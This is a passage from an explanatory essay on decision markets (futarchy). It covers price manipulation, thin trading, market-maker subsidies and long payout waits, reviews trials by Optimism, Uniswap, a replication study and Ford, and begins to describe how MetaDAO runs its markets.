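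Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a price manipulation of the same size could last longer in a larger market, because it would cost more to undo and an expensive trade looks more like one based on inside information. Hanson's argument suggests the opposite, since traders earn more by correcting a larger mistake. Nobody has yet run the experiment in a very large market.

Even when manipulated prices partly recover, they can do so too slowly for a decision. Suppose an opponent of the congestion charge pushes the adopted price from 0.62 down to 0.57 and the rejected price from 0.58 up to 0.63. If these prices recovered as slowly as Manifold's, they would be about 0.59 and 0.61 two months later, and the council would still think the charge was harmful. Averaging prices over two weeks, as Hanson suggests for national laws, would not help much, because the Manifold markets took a month to undo 31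 per cent of the push.

### How a public policy market would compare

The manipulator's budget explains much of the difference between the laboratory results. Manipulators failed when they shared the work and paid for their own losses, and succeeded when one person controlled a third of the cash and had no reason to avoid losing it. A company that would lose billions from a new law is more like the second case, because it could easily outspend a small market without waiting for allies to contribute. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, see a similar danger from "deep-pocketed partisans" in political betting markets. If a law's costs are spread thinly over millions of people, though, none of them has much reason to pay to distort the price.

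Traders in a policy market would usually know what the main lobbies want, just as traders in the 2006 experiment knew what the manipulators wanted, but they would know less about how much a lobby was willing to spend or which anonymous orders came from it. Knowing that manipulators were present helped only a little in the Exeter experiment, where the highest price was right 75 per cent of the time when traders knew and 68 per cent when they did not. Hanson's rule that OldTek's chief executive must trade under his own name would help with an obvious manipulator, provided he could not trade through friends.

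Refunds make the problem worse, because they make a successful attack nearly free. A lobby that wants to stop the congestion charge can sell adopted contracts until their price falls from 0.62 to 0.55, below the rejected price of 0.58. If a binding market then rejects the charge, the exchange refunds the lobby, which loses only the use of its money in the meantime. A lobby that wants the charge can do the same by selling rejected contracts. For either lobby, selling contracts on the option it opposes is cheaper than buying contracts on the option it favours, because bets on the winning option have to settle.

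The refunds also weaken Hanson's reason for expecting help from informed traders. Someone who buys adopted contracts at 0.55, knowing they are worth 0.62, earns nothing if the charge fails. In the earlier example, nine people found it worth spending $1,000 on research in a market with a manipulator. If there were only a 10 per cent chance that their bets would count, expected profits would fall by nine-tenths, only one person would do the research, and half the uncertainty would remain instead of a tenth. A trader rich enough to push the adopted price back above 0.58 could make the bets count, but would have to outspend the lobby.

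Officials would also face the uncertainty that made the Exeter managers so cautious, since no one can guarantee that an open market has no manipulators. This is an argument for making the market binding, because in the manipulated rounds, automatically adopting the highest-priced policy would have earned more on average than the managers' votes did. But in 5 of the 14 sessions, keeping the status quo would have been better still. A rule that acted only when the highest price was at least four times the next would have avoided most of the mistakes, but it would also have kept the status quo in three-quarters of the manipulated markets. The rule might also work less well in practice, because the Exeter manipulators were trying to persuade four people, whereas manipulators who knew the rule would have traded to meet it.

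## How thin trading limits what prices can tell

A manipulated price recovers when other people notice the mistake and have a reason to correct it. A market on a city's congestion charge may have no such people. A few transport economists, council officials and delivery firms know something useful about W, and most other people know that they don't. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem. In the extreme case, one person has information and everyone else knows that they themselves have none, so nobody will bet against that person and the price never reflects the information.

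In theory, even a market with many participants can fail this way. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that rational traders who have already insured against their risks should not bet against each other. One side's gain is the other's loss, so an offer to bet suggests that the person making it knows something. People still trade in real markets because some of them bet for fun, to show off or because they overrate their own judgment. Many such people bet on football and presidential elections, but very few are interested in betting on road pricing.

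### What a correction is worth

A sponsor can solve the first problem by paying for an automated market maker that will always trade. The usual choice is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which Chen and Pennock (2010) called the de facto standard in *Designing Markets for Prediction*. It is the same formula used to pay Ben for moving a forecast, adapted to sell contracts. The sponsor expects to lose money, so traders as a group can expect to gain, which gives even perfectly rational people a reason to take part.

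Suppose there are n possible outcomes, and a contract on outcome i pays $1 if it happens. Let q_i be the number of those contracts that traders hold. The market maker calculates

C = b ln(e^(q_1/b) + e^(q_2/b) + … + e^(q_n/b)),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises C. The price of contract i is e^(q_i/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets, so the prices always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many contracts someone must buy to move a price. If all the prices start equal, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n.

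Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a market maker with a liquidity parameter b of $1,000 and two outcomes can lose at most $693. Both prices start at 0.50. To raise one price to 0.60, a trader must buy 1,000 × ln(0.60/0.40), or about 405 contracts. They cost 1,000 × (ln 2.5 − ln 2) = $223, about 55 cents each. A trader who knows that the true probability is 0.60 expects them to pay $243, for a profit of about $20. If the market is conditional on an option with a 10 per cent chance of being taken, the exchange will probably refund the bet, and the expected profit falls to about $2.

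An afternoon of research costs far more than that. Four hours at $50 an hour cost $200, so the sponsor would need a much larger b to make the work worthwhile.

| b | Most the sponsor can lose | Trader's expected profit if the bet is sure to count | Expected profit if it has a 10% chance of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $693 | $20 | $2 |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | $201 | $20 |
| $100,000 | $69,315 | $2,014 | $201 |

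In the last row, the sponsor's expected cost is at most a tenth of $69,315, because the sponsor also loses nothing when the option is not taken. The sponsor must still have the full amount available.

Small errors are even less rewarding to correct. In *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, Hanson gives the trader's expected profit as the market's liquidity times the square of the price change times the chance that the condition is met. The change is squared because someone correcting an error half as large buys half as many contracts and makes half as much on each. Moving the adopted price of W from 0.58 to 0.62 would earn about $3 at b = $1,000, or $1.70 if the council is equally likely to adopt or reject the charge. For that trade to cover $200 of research, b would have to be about $120,000, and the sponsor could lose about $84,000. A city might well risk that much for advice on a charge that will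 raise millions, but not for advice on a bus stop.

Chen and Pennock describe the choice of b as "more art than science". If b is too small, a few trades swing the price widely, and if it is too large, they barely move it. They report a variant in which b grows with trading volume, paid for by prices that add up to slightly more than 1. This helps a market that attracts many trades, but it does little for one where nobody has traded yet.

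Hanson would instead start the subsidy near zero and raise it steadily, so that people with the same information compete to sell it first. The sponsor then pays roughly what the second-cheapest supplier would have charged. An expert with no rivals could still wait for the subsidy to peak. Hanson also suggests making the subsidy roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the market's estimate of the chance of adoption, because advice is worth less once the decision is nearly certain. This saves money but makes unlikely proposals even harder to rescue. An option with a 10 per cent chance of adoption would get 36 per cent of the subsidy it would get at 50 per cent, and the trader's $2 would fall to about 70 cents.

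### Five years without the money

The example above ignores the wait for payment. W comes out five years after the decision, and a trader who can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere could turn each dollar into $1.22 by then. Even the first contract, bought for 50 cents and worth 60, returns only 20 per cent. If the exchange pays no interest, a trader who intends to hold until the end would do better not to buy any.

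*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains how long waits for a payout distort prices as well as reduce trade. Suppose an event five years away has a 5 per cent chance of happening and its contract costs 10 cents. Betting against it means putting up 90 cents to get back 95 on average, a return of under 6 per cent over five years. The price would have to exceed 22 cents before betting against the event paid more than keeping the money in a bank. Buyers of the overpriced contract tie up only 10 cents per contract, so prices of long shots can stay too high, and prices of near-certainties too low.

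The same arithmetic can make prices a poor guide to the congestion charge. Suppose everyone knows that W will average 0.62 with the charge and 0.58 without it. At 4 per cent interest, buying the adopted contract and holding it is profitable only if its price is below 0.51, and selling it is profitable only if the price is above 0.69. For the rejected contract, the limits are 0.48 and 0.65. The rejected contract could therefore trade above the adopted one, and no one who planned to wait for the statistics would have a reason to correct the prices. Traders can leave early by selling to someone else, but the buyer will want a discount for waiting out the remaining years.

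Paying interest on traders' deposits would narrow these ranges. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) interprets Kalshi's interest payments and Polymarket's rewards for holding certain positions as attempts to do this. Contracts that pay in index-fund shares, as Hanson proposed for national welfare, would do the same for people who want to own such a fund anyway. Traders who expect to earn more elsewhere will still stay out at some prices. If the exchange pays 4 per cent and a trader expects 7 per cent elsewhere, that trader won't trade the adopted contract at any price between 0.54 and 0.67.

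### What people trade

Kalshi and Polymarket together still traded less than $5 billion a month in September 2025 (Pew Research Center, *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, 2026). Their volume more than doubled between May and July 2026, to $53 billion, mostly because of sports (Radde, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026).

These figures overstate how much money people put in, because they count every contract at the $1 it might pay, even one bought for 5 cents. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026) makes the same point about its finding that American football accounted for 59 per cent of volume on 13 September. The percentages are still a fair guide to what interests traders.

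| Topic | Share of Kalshi volume, July 2024 to April 2026 | Share of Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics, including elections | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

Pew Research Center sorts trades by topic and not by whether the contract is conditional, so its figures don't show how much people trade in decision markets. But the political total owes a great deal to elections. In October and November 2024, around the presidential election, politics made up 90 per cent of Kalshi's volume and 65 per cent of Polymarket's. (Kalshi did not yet offer sports.)

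People traded $2.7 billion on the 2026 American elections, 93 per cent of it on races for Congress and for governor, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). Referendums, in which voters choose a policy directly, fall into a catch-all category of state and local contests that attracted $174 million. Even if all of that had been traded on referendums, it would equal about a third of 1 per cent of the two exchanges' volume in July alone. Traders in referendum contracts also usually bet on whether a measure will pass, not on what it would do.

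Individual political markets are often small too. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that politics had more trades per market than any other subject on Kalshi, but the median was only 127. The median trade on the exchange was for 40 contracts. A market with 127 trades of that size would have about $5,000 in potential payouts, a small sum for a company fighting a new law. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that people who mostly bet on politics made a median of 13 trades in six weeks, and their average trade was about $6. Those who mostly bet on sports made a median of 69 trades. The sample came from people who had traded on ten popular events, so it probably overstates activity in obscure markets. Science, where one might look for questions about a policy's effects, trails well behind sports, cryptocurrency and politics in the Polymarket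 data of *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026).

The large exchanges match buyers with sellers directly, so they have little need for Hanson's formula. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Polymarket dropped its automated market maker once it had enough volume. Markets on policy questions do not yet have enough volume, so someone will have to pay for their liquidity.

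### Whether the decision maker should pay

Whoever will use the price is the obvious party to pay for the market's losses. Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, model a farmer who must decide how hard to work her fields before she knows how much rain will fall. Weather experts can find out more at a cost. If only experts trade, a commercial market maker will refuse to operate because it would lose on every trade. The farmer will accept those losses because the price helps her decide how hard to work. She lets the price respond less to the experts' orders than their information warrants, so that they profit, and corrects for this when she interprets the price.

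The sponsor still buys less information than would be best for everyone, because she has to cover the experts' profits as well as their costs. As the number of experts grows, the amount of research approaches 79 per cent of the ideal. The sponsor of a public market also pays for information that everyone can read in the price, as *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on LessWrong, points out. If one city runs a good market on congestion charging, its neighbours learn from it for free, so each city has a reason to wait for another to go first.

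Tetlock and Hahn also found that a decision maker may not have to subsidize the market. Suppose the farmer promises to act on the price, and a stakeholder, such as a grain buyer, profits if she plants more. Nobody else knows how strong this interest is, or even whether the stakeholder wants her to plant more or less. The stakeholder will trade to influence her. As in Hanson's model of manipulation, this gives the informed trader someone to win money from, so a commercial market maker is willing to open. The price then removes half of the original uncertainty about the rain. That fraction doesn't depend on how badly the stakeholder wants to influence the farmer, because if the stakeholder's typical orders double, the informed trader's orders double too. The farmer needs to add a subsidy only when stakeholders have little at stake compared with what the informed trader knows.

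This is the best theoretical reason to hope that binding markets would be busier than advisory ones, but it depends on every bet being settled. The farmer's choice can't change the rainfall, so a stakeholder who pushes the price the wrong way always loses money. In a decision market, bets are refunded if the proposal is rejected, so a lobby that defeats the proposal by pushing the price the wrong way loses nothing, and informed traders win nothing from it. Tetlock and Hahn themselves say that little is known about markets in which the decision affects the outcome being bet on.

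### Stretching the subsidy

A combinatorial market lets people bet on any combination of answers to a set of questions, such as "the charge is adopted, fuel prices rise and W is high". Hanson showed that this need not cost the sponsor more than separate markets. With b = $1,000, separate markets on ten yes-or-no questions could lose at most 10 × $1,000 × ln 2, or about $6,931. A single market maker covering all 1,024 combinations of answers could lose at most $1,000 × ln 1,024, which is the same amount. The logarithmic rule also suits conditional bets especially well. Hanson (2007) proved in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that it is the only market scoring rule under which a bet on W given adoption leaves the estimated chance of adoption unchanged.

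Prices for combinations are hard to compute because each new question doubles the number of combinations, and thirty questions have more than a billion. A program can approximate the prices, but traders who find a pattern in its errors can drain the sponsor's money. One way round this is to store only the direct links between questions, in a structure known as a Bayes net. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes DAGGRE, a project on foreign events paid for by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It had about 100 questions open at a time and some 300 users a month, or about three users per question even before counting combinations. It paid users for taking part but not for being right.

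Combinatorial markets make better use of existing traders, but they don't make it more profitable to research an unlikely option. In *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, Bailey hopes they will also attract people who want insurance. A shopkeeper who fears that the charge will go ahead and turn out badly could buy contracts that pay only if that happens, and would accept a loss on average, as people do with fire insurance. Bailey also sees a risk that publicly showing how unlikely an option is will discourage people from correcting its price.

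Settling the bets on an earlier measure would shorten the wait. If the statistics office published a version of W after one year, with the same averages of 0.62 and 0.58, the range in which nobody gains from trading would shrink to between 0.60 and 0.63 for the adopted contract and between 0.56 and 0.60 for the rejected one. The ranges would then only just touch, so traders would have a reason to keep the prices in the right order even without interest. But a policy's effects after one year may be smaller than its effects after five, or may be the opposite, as when roadworks come before better buses. The wait is less of a problem for a company, because its share price already reflects guesses about later years and traders can sell their shares on the ordinary market once the board has decided.

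A sponsor could also run many markets and settle only one, drawn at random. Suppose an agency runs a hundred markets with b = $100,000 in each. It can lose at most $69,315, because only one market will count. A hundred ordinary markets with b = $1,000 have the same maximum total loss, and a trader who corrects one price from 0.50 to 0.60 expects the same $20 either way, so the subsidy buys no more research. The trader also has to put up $22,314 instead of $223 to make that correction, though the exchange could let the same deposit back bets in all hundred markets. The agency does save money on measuring outcomes. If each policy needs a $500,000 randomised trial, the agency pays for one trial instead of a hundred.

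## Trials that compared market choices with outcomes

A thin or easily manipulated market may still be worth using if it chooses better than the committee it would replace. Few organisations have compared the two. Optimism, which runs a family of linked blockchains and makes grants to projects that build on them, did so in 2025 by letting a market and a committee choose from the same list of projects.

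### A play-money market against a grants council

Optimism wanted to increase its total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the assets people have deposited in financial services on its blockchains. It drew up a list of 22 projects, from which its Grants Council and the market each chose five to receive grants of 100,000 OP, Optimism's own token. Optimism asked traders which projects would increase TVL most if they received the grant. Traders who thought the current forecast for a project was too low bought "up" tokens, and those who thought it too high bought "down" tokens. The contest was judged on TVL growth over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

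A company called Butter ran the market with play money. Newcomers got 50 play tokens, and people with a record of involvement in Optimism got more, to imitate a real market in which informed people bet larger sums. The best forecasters would win OP. The free tokens attracted fake accounts, and Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten of those who signed up. The 430 remaining forecasters, 88.6 per cent of whom had never taken part in Optimism's decisions, made 5,898 trades.

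| Project | Market's rank and forecast growth | Council's rank and score |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 ($59 million) | 2 (27) |
| SuperForm | 2 ($48 million) | 3 (26) |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 ($47 million) | 6 (16) |
| Avantis | 4 ($44 million) | Outside the top ten |
| Polynomial | 5 ($41.2 million) | Outside the top ten |
| Silo | 6 ($41.2 million) | 8 (10) |
| Extra Finance | 7 ($39.7 million) | 1 (34) |
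| Reservoir | 8 ($38.8 million) | 5 (17) |
| Gyroscope | 10 ($37.4 million) | 4 (19) |

The two rankings were fairly similar. Seven projects were in both top tens (Optimism counted six), whereas two random lists would share four or five. Rocket Pool and SuperForm were in both top fives, which left only three differing picks on each side to compare.

The market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, a market pick that missed the council's top five by one point. Two more points would have put it in the council's five and removed most of the difference. A random choice of five projects would have included it 23 per cent of the time.

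The market also picked the two projects whose TVL grew most, which a random draw would do only about 4 per cent of the time. This is better evidence of skill, but Optimism had specified total growth as its measure in advance. The market also picked the worst performer among the projects either side chose. Optimism suggests that traders may favour risky projects while committees choose safe ones. That could be true, but the two sides differed on only three picks each, which is too few to tell.

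The market's first choice, Rocket Pool, stayed at zero. There seems to have been some confusion about whether deposits of its token, rETH, in other services would count, or only deposits in Rocket Pool's own service. The council did little better here, since it ranked Rocket Pool second.

One council member complained that the council made "a poor control group" and suggested random selection as a better one. The council normally seeks out applicants and examines detailed plans. This time, the member wrote, it got a list of names with almost nothing about what each project would do with the money, and the member left some votes blank. The Optimism Foundation replied that it had advised the council to run the process as usual and that any change was the council's own decision. Either way, the market seems to have beaten a council that was working below its normal standard.

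### Whether the grants caused the growth

Traders in the contest forecast how much each project would grow if it received a grant. They could do this correctly by finding projects that would have grown just as fast without one, but giving money to those projects wouldn't increase their growth. To find the best use of a grant, Optimism also needed forecasts of growth without it. Leaving those out is like publishing, in the congestion-charge example, the price of 0.62 for adopting the charge but no price for not adopting it.

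Optimism later tried to estimate the effect of the grants by comparing projects just above and just below the market's cutoff. Polynomial and Silo, ranked fifth and sixth, had final prices of 0.41237 and 0.41201, so it was close to chance which of them won a grant from the market. According to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, the grants appeared to raise TVL. But once the analysts adjusted for each project's earlier TVL trend, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

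This doesn't show that the grants failed. The analysis used 8,514 daily observations, but they came from only 22 projects, five of which had won grants through the market. The other 17 were a poor comparison group because the council had awarded the same sum to five of them, including Silo. If those grants worked, they would have hidden some of the effect of the market's grants.

Butter has advertised that its market "produced" $22.5 million in TVL, compared with $2.5 million from the council's selections. The market's projects did grow more in total, but neither of Optimism's analyses shows that the grants caused the growth.

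Some of the growth may not have come from new deposits, because TVL is measured in dollars and rises when the deposited tokens gain value. The council member asked to see the results in euros and in ether, a cryptocurrency, and noted that the dollar had fallen by about 10 per cent against the euro since the contest opened.

Before trading began, a forum user, joanbp, raised another objection in *Futarchy experiment*. Forecasters would gain if their own predictions came true, so joanbp worried that they would back whichever projects were easiest to hype. An organiser replied that a distorted price gives others a reason to correct it, and that the rewards depended on actual TVL. But hype can bring in actual deposits, so tying rewards to TVL doesn't answer the objection. joanbp suggested choosing a measure that people would do good by gaming.

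### Uniswap's real-money round

The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, tried decision markets with real money in July 2025. Four lending services (Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus) competed for $100,000 to expand on Unichain, Uniswap's own blockchain. Traders had five days to bet with USDC, a digital token worth a dollar, and the bets would settle a month later (Geer 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*).

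The Uniswap Foundation originally planned to measure results over three months. The final version, described in the foundation's *About the Conditional Funding Markets (CFM) category*, used each service's average total value locked (TVL) over 30 days, including money that borrowers had taken out.

The Uniswap Foundation announced on 11 July that Morpho had won the grant (*Winner of Unichain growth CFM 1*, 2025). Walsh (2025), in *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*, reports $70,000 of trading and a 30-day average TVL of $207 million for Morpho. Walsh gives no figures for the three losers, so readers can't judge from this result whether the market chose well. Morpho had also written in its application that its TVL on Unichain had reached $128 million in one month and would probably keep growing at a similar rate, so it was an obvious favourite with or without the grant.

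In AlphaGrowth's *RAC FM🦝Chatting CFMs on Unichain wif Bryan & Kyle* (2025), an online talk, two people from the agency that entered Compound in the contest said that only about 28 people traded. They had an interest in the outcome and were speaking from memory. One of them, Bryan, concluded that "wisdom of the crowds requires crowds". He had spent five or six hours discussing the design with the organisers, and still needed three or four hours of trading to understand it.

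According to Bryan, each service had two markets, one forecasting its TVL with the grant and the other forecasting its TVL without it, and the grant went to the service with the biggest difference between the two forecasts. Geer describes a simpler rule, in which the service with the highest forecast wins. If Bryan is right, Uniswap had fixed the main fault in Optimism's question.

The second market also gave applicants a cheap way to cheat. Bryan, a losing competitor, believes that someone at Morpho widened the gap by betting on a high TVL with the grant and a low TVL without it, though this is a guess. He said the second bet cost nothing because the "without" market would never settle if Morpho won. Refunds give the same advantage to a lobby that sells contracts on the policy it opposes. The first bet had to settle, and on Bryan's figures it would have made money because Morpho beat its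 forecast.

Bryan's own trading was just as hard to interpret. He knew that Compound planned to do very little, so he bet against it, apparently in the market on what would happen without a grant, and came second on the leaderboard. Markets are supposed to draw out private knowledge this way. But a lower "without" price also made Compound's bid look better, so an outsider could not have known whether he was sharing information or helping his client. The agency AlphaGrowth treated traders as voters in its application, *Unichain growth CFM 1*, and urged them to "Vote Compound, Vote Growth".

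The trial was expensive for its size. Uniswap Foundation's *Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs* set aside $100,000 to subsidise traders and liquidity over two rounds, the same amount as the first grant. The second round, with two grants of $400,000, was due to open on 11 August, but on 14 August the speakers from AlphaGrowth still described it as upcoming.

Filecoin, a data-storage network, had even less success attracting traders. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes play-money markets on which projects would end up in the top or bottom tenth of a funding round. The market on the top tenth gave clear predictions for four projects, and two were right. Many prices didn't move even after the results came out, when anyone could have made a certain profit. These markets predicted who would get money rather than what the money would achieve, so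 they are hardly a test of decision markets.

### Choosing studies to replicate

A cleaner trial comes from social science, where researchers often repeat published experiments to check the results but lack the resources to repeat them all. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used a market to choose which experiments to repeat. They began with 41 experiments published in the journal PNAS between 2015 and 2018, all conducted on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Over two weeks, 162 researchers with $50 each made 4,412 trades. A share in a study paid out if a repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

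Everyone knew the decision rule in advance. The organisers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. The random draw gave every study some chance of selection, which Chen and colleagues had proved necessary for honest incentives. (Yiling Chen worked on both papers.)

Each of the 17 middle studies had a 2/17 chance of selection, so a winning share in one of them paid 8.5 tokens (17/2) instead of one. The larger payment offset the small chance of selection, so traders could still read the price as a probability.

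Five teams then repeated the 26 selected studies, with samples that were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals.

| Studies | Average forecast | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with the highest prices | 86.6% | 10 (83%) |
| 12 with the lowest prices | 29.6% | 4 (33%) |
| 2 chosen at random | About 63% | 0 |

Market prices seem to have separated strong studies from weak ones, but the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 52 to 98 per cent for the high-priced group and from 10 to 65 per cent for the low-priced group. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.51 (p = 0.008). Holzmeister and colleagues had decided beforehand to call p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 only "suggestive". They had also expected a stronger correlation, because they chose studies from the two extremes of the price range.

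Earlier results give another reason for caution. *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (Replication Index, 2021) points out that in two rounds of prediction markets on replications, the first round predicted 20 of 22 outcomes correctly and the second only 10 of 19, no better than chance.

Trading added very little to what the researchers could have learned from a survey. Before the market opened, the same 162 people had answered a survey about how likely each study was to replicate, without being paid for accuracy. Their average answers correlated at 0.48 with the outcomes and 0.90 with the market prices. The mean squared error was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey; answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25. Holzmeister and colleagues accept that a simple poll may be the more practical tool. The survey may have benefited from the market, though, since people who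 are about to bet have a reason to think about the studies first.

This trial avoided two difficulties that a policy market would face. Repeating a study doesn't change whether its finding is true, so the choice of studies should cause little or no decision selection bias. A failed replication is also useful because it warns other scientists about a doubtful result, but a government that copied the trial's selection rule would have to carry out the policies that traders rated lowest.

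### Ford's market on car features

The carmaker Ford used an internal market for similar screening. Employees traded on how well proposed car features would do in the company's consumer research, so that Ford could focus its research on promising ideas. The contracts were conditional on Ford researching the feature. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), by the economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz, found that traders were too optimistic about the weak ideas.

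Conditional contracts can produce this bias even if nobody is naturally optimistic. Like Dynomight's traders, employees who recognise a weak idea have little reason to bet against it. If others agree with them, Ford drops the idea and the bet earns nothing.

The replication market did not have this problem, because the organisers tested the 12 lowest-priced studies and paid the people who had bet against them. A company can do the same by paying to research a few unpopular features. It could also settle the contracts on something it can observe without research, such as the market's closing price, but then employees would earn money by guessing what their colleagues think, and the price might have little to do with what customers want.

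### Ranking options and forecasting amounts

Optimism's market ranked some of the fastest-growing projects highly but greatly overestimated growth. Its forecasts for the five winners totaled about $239 million, while the council member put their actual growth at about $31 million. The average forecast was about $42 million too high, roughly twice the gap between the market's first and tenth choices. The ranking could still be useful because most of the errors were in the same direction.

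Optimism suggests several reasons for the high forecasts. Traders used play money, so they lost nothing by exaggerating, and some may have been trying to win grants for their favourite projects. The market also opened with 50 million play tokens of liquidity, a number that may have influenced their forecasts. The projects' own growth estimates were lower than the market's.

An error that raises every forecast equally matters when an organisation has to decide whether a grant is worth making, but not when it will make five grants regardless. If Optimism had been willing to fund any project forecast to add at least $20 million, all of the market's top ten would have qualified, since the lowest forecast among them was $37.4 million. The five that won grants actually grew by about $6 million on average.

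Comparing the adopted price with the rejected price removes the effect of traders' general optimism, but not of their optimism about the policy itself. If twice as many traders support the congestion charge as oppose it, the supporters may push up the adopted price and leave the rejected price unchanged.

Uniswap's market underestimated the result, unlike Optimism's. Bryan recalled a forecast of about $186 million for Morpho and a result of $250 million, while the Foundation put the result at $207 million. The forecast was therefore between $21 million and $64 million too low, in a period when, he said, crypto prices were rising fast. The error was much smaller than Optimism's in proportion to the outcome, and trading with real money may have helped. But Uniswap's traders also had an easier task, because they were predicting a level of TVL, most of which Morpho already had, rather than a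 change in TVL.

The replication market did well at both tasks. Its prices implied 10.4 successes in the top group and 3.6 in the bottom group, and the actual numbers were 10 and 4. Such a close match must be partly luck, because one more success in either group would have changed that group's replication rate by 8 percentage points.

### What a decisive trial would need

Optimism compared three projects with three others, which is far too few. Let d be the true difference in average growth between the market's picks and the council's, measured in standard deviations of growth across projects. By a standard approximation, a trial that is to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold needs about

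15.7 / d²

projects on each side. If the market's picks were better by half a standard deviation, the trial would need about 63 projects on each side. With three disagreements per round, that would take 21 rounds. Three projects on each side would be enough only for a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations. Even these figures are too hopeful for TVL, because the formula works best when no single project can dominate the total as Balancer & Beets did.

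The trial would also have to fund projects by lottery, to measure how much growth the grants cause. Suppose the market and the council each draw up a list from the same information, and a coin flip decides whether each listed project gets a grant. The market's projects grow by $12 million on average with a grant and $9 million without, and the council's grow by $6 million with a grant and $1 million without. The market is better at finding projects that grow, so it would win a comparison like Optimism's. But the council is better at choosing where to spend money, because its grants add $5 million each and the market's add $3 million. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many projects as detecting the same difference between two averages, or roughly 250 on each side in the earlier example. To give traders a reason to bet according to their beliefs, the organiser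 would also have to pay out on every possible outcome of the lottery, as in the replication market.

Everyone should agree on the measurements before the trial starts, because an analyst who knows which side is ahead could easily change the result by measuring differently. A dispute over the council's ordinary grants, in the discussion of Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, shows how much discretion analysts can have. The analysts measured the growth of a project called Bedrock from 20 March, although it received no tokens until 29 May. They also divided its growth by the full grant of 235,000 OP, when Optimism had delivered only 94,000. A critic calculated that using the delivered amount would by itself raise Bedrock's result from $5.43 to $13.59 of TVL per token. The analysts had also credited each grant with only 1 to 50 per cent of its project's growth, to allow for other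 incentive programmes.

The trial should compare the market with a random draw, an unpaid survey of the same traders, and a simple rule such as funding whichever projects have grown fastest, as well as with a council. The survey predicted replications nearly as well as the market did, and Optimism's follow-up suggests that past growth would have predicted much of what happened there. An organisation that awards dozens of small grants a year could eventually collect enough cases for such a trial, but a city deciding once whether to charge drivers would have to rely on evidence from other kinds of decisions.

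## Organisations that let markets decide

Some of that evidence comes from organisations that already commit to following market prices when they make decisions. The longest-running case is MetaDAO, which has used conditional markets to make its own decisions since November 2023 and now also runs them for other groups.

MetaDAO is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that keeps its treasury and rules in software on a blockchain. Members own tokens, which work somewhat like shares. Most DAOs decide by voting, with one vote per token, and turnout is usually very low. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, points out that small holders have little reason to study a proposal. Hanson makes the same complaint about voters in general. Strnad also cites a survey in which fewer than ten holders or delegates controlled most of the votes in 17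 of 21 DAOs. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) discussed futarchy on its blog as an alternative model of governance nine years before MetaDAO tried it.

MetaDAO uses asset futarchy, which measures welfare by the market price of the organisation's own token. A proposal passes if traders think the token will be worth more if the proposal is adopted than if it is rejected. Hanson's plan for firing OldTek's chief executive worked the same way, with shares in place of tokens.

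### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a DAO for $60,000 to build a new feature. The DAO has 10 million tokens, trading at $1.00 each. Except where noted, the rules here come from Solana Compass' *MetaDAO*, a guide to the project as of late 2026. MetaDAO is still adjusting them, and each DAO can set its own.

The developer writes a proposal and attaches code that would send $60,000 from the treasury to her account. Anyone can do this, but the proposal goes live only when supporters have staked enough tokens on it, by default between 200,000 and 1.5 million. They risk nothing by staking, so the requirement keeps out spam but not bad ideas. Only one proposal can be live at a time.

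Traders deposit dollars (as USDC) or tokens in a program called a conditional vault. For each dollar, the vault issues one pass-dollar and one fail-dollar, and for each token, one pass-token and one fail-token. The pass-dollars and fail-dollars are the same as the "if adopted" and "if rejected" dollars in the congestion-charge example. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* explains that a blockchain cannot reverse a completed trade, so the vault has to provide for refunds from the start.

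People trade pass-tokens for pass-dollars in the pass market and fail-tokens for fail-dollars in the fail market. MetaDAO first matched buyers with sellers directly, but the markets were too thin. Neodyme's *Security Peer Review* (2024), a code audit that MetaDAO commissioned, describes the switch to an automated market maker, which keeps the product of the tokens and dollars in its pool constant. The DAO now supplies the pool by moving half of its ordinary trading funds into the two markets. If the pass market holds 100,000 pass-tokens and 100,000 pass-dollars, a trader who wants to raise the price by 3 per cent has to add only 100,000 × (√1.03 − 1), or about $1,490, if nobody trades against them.

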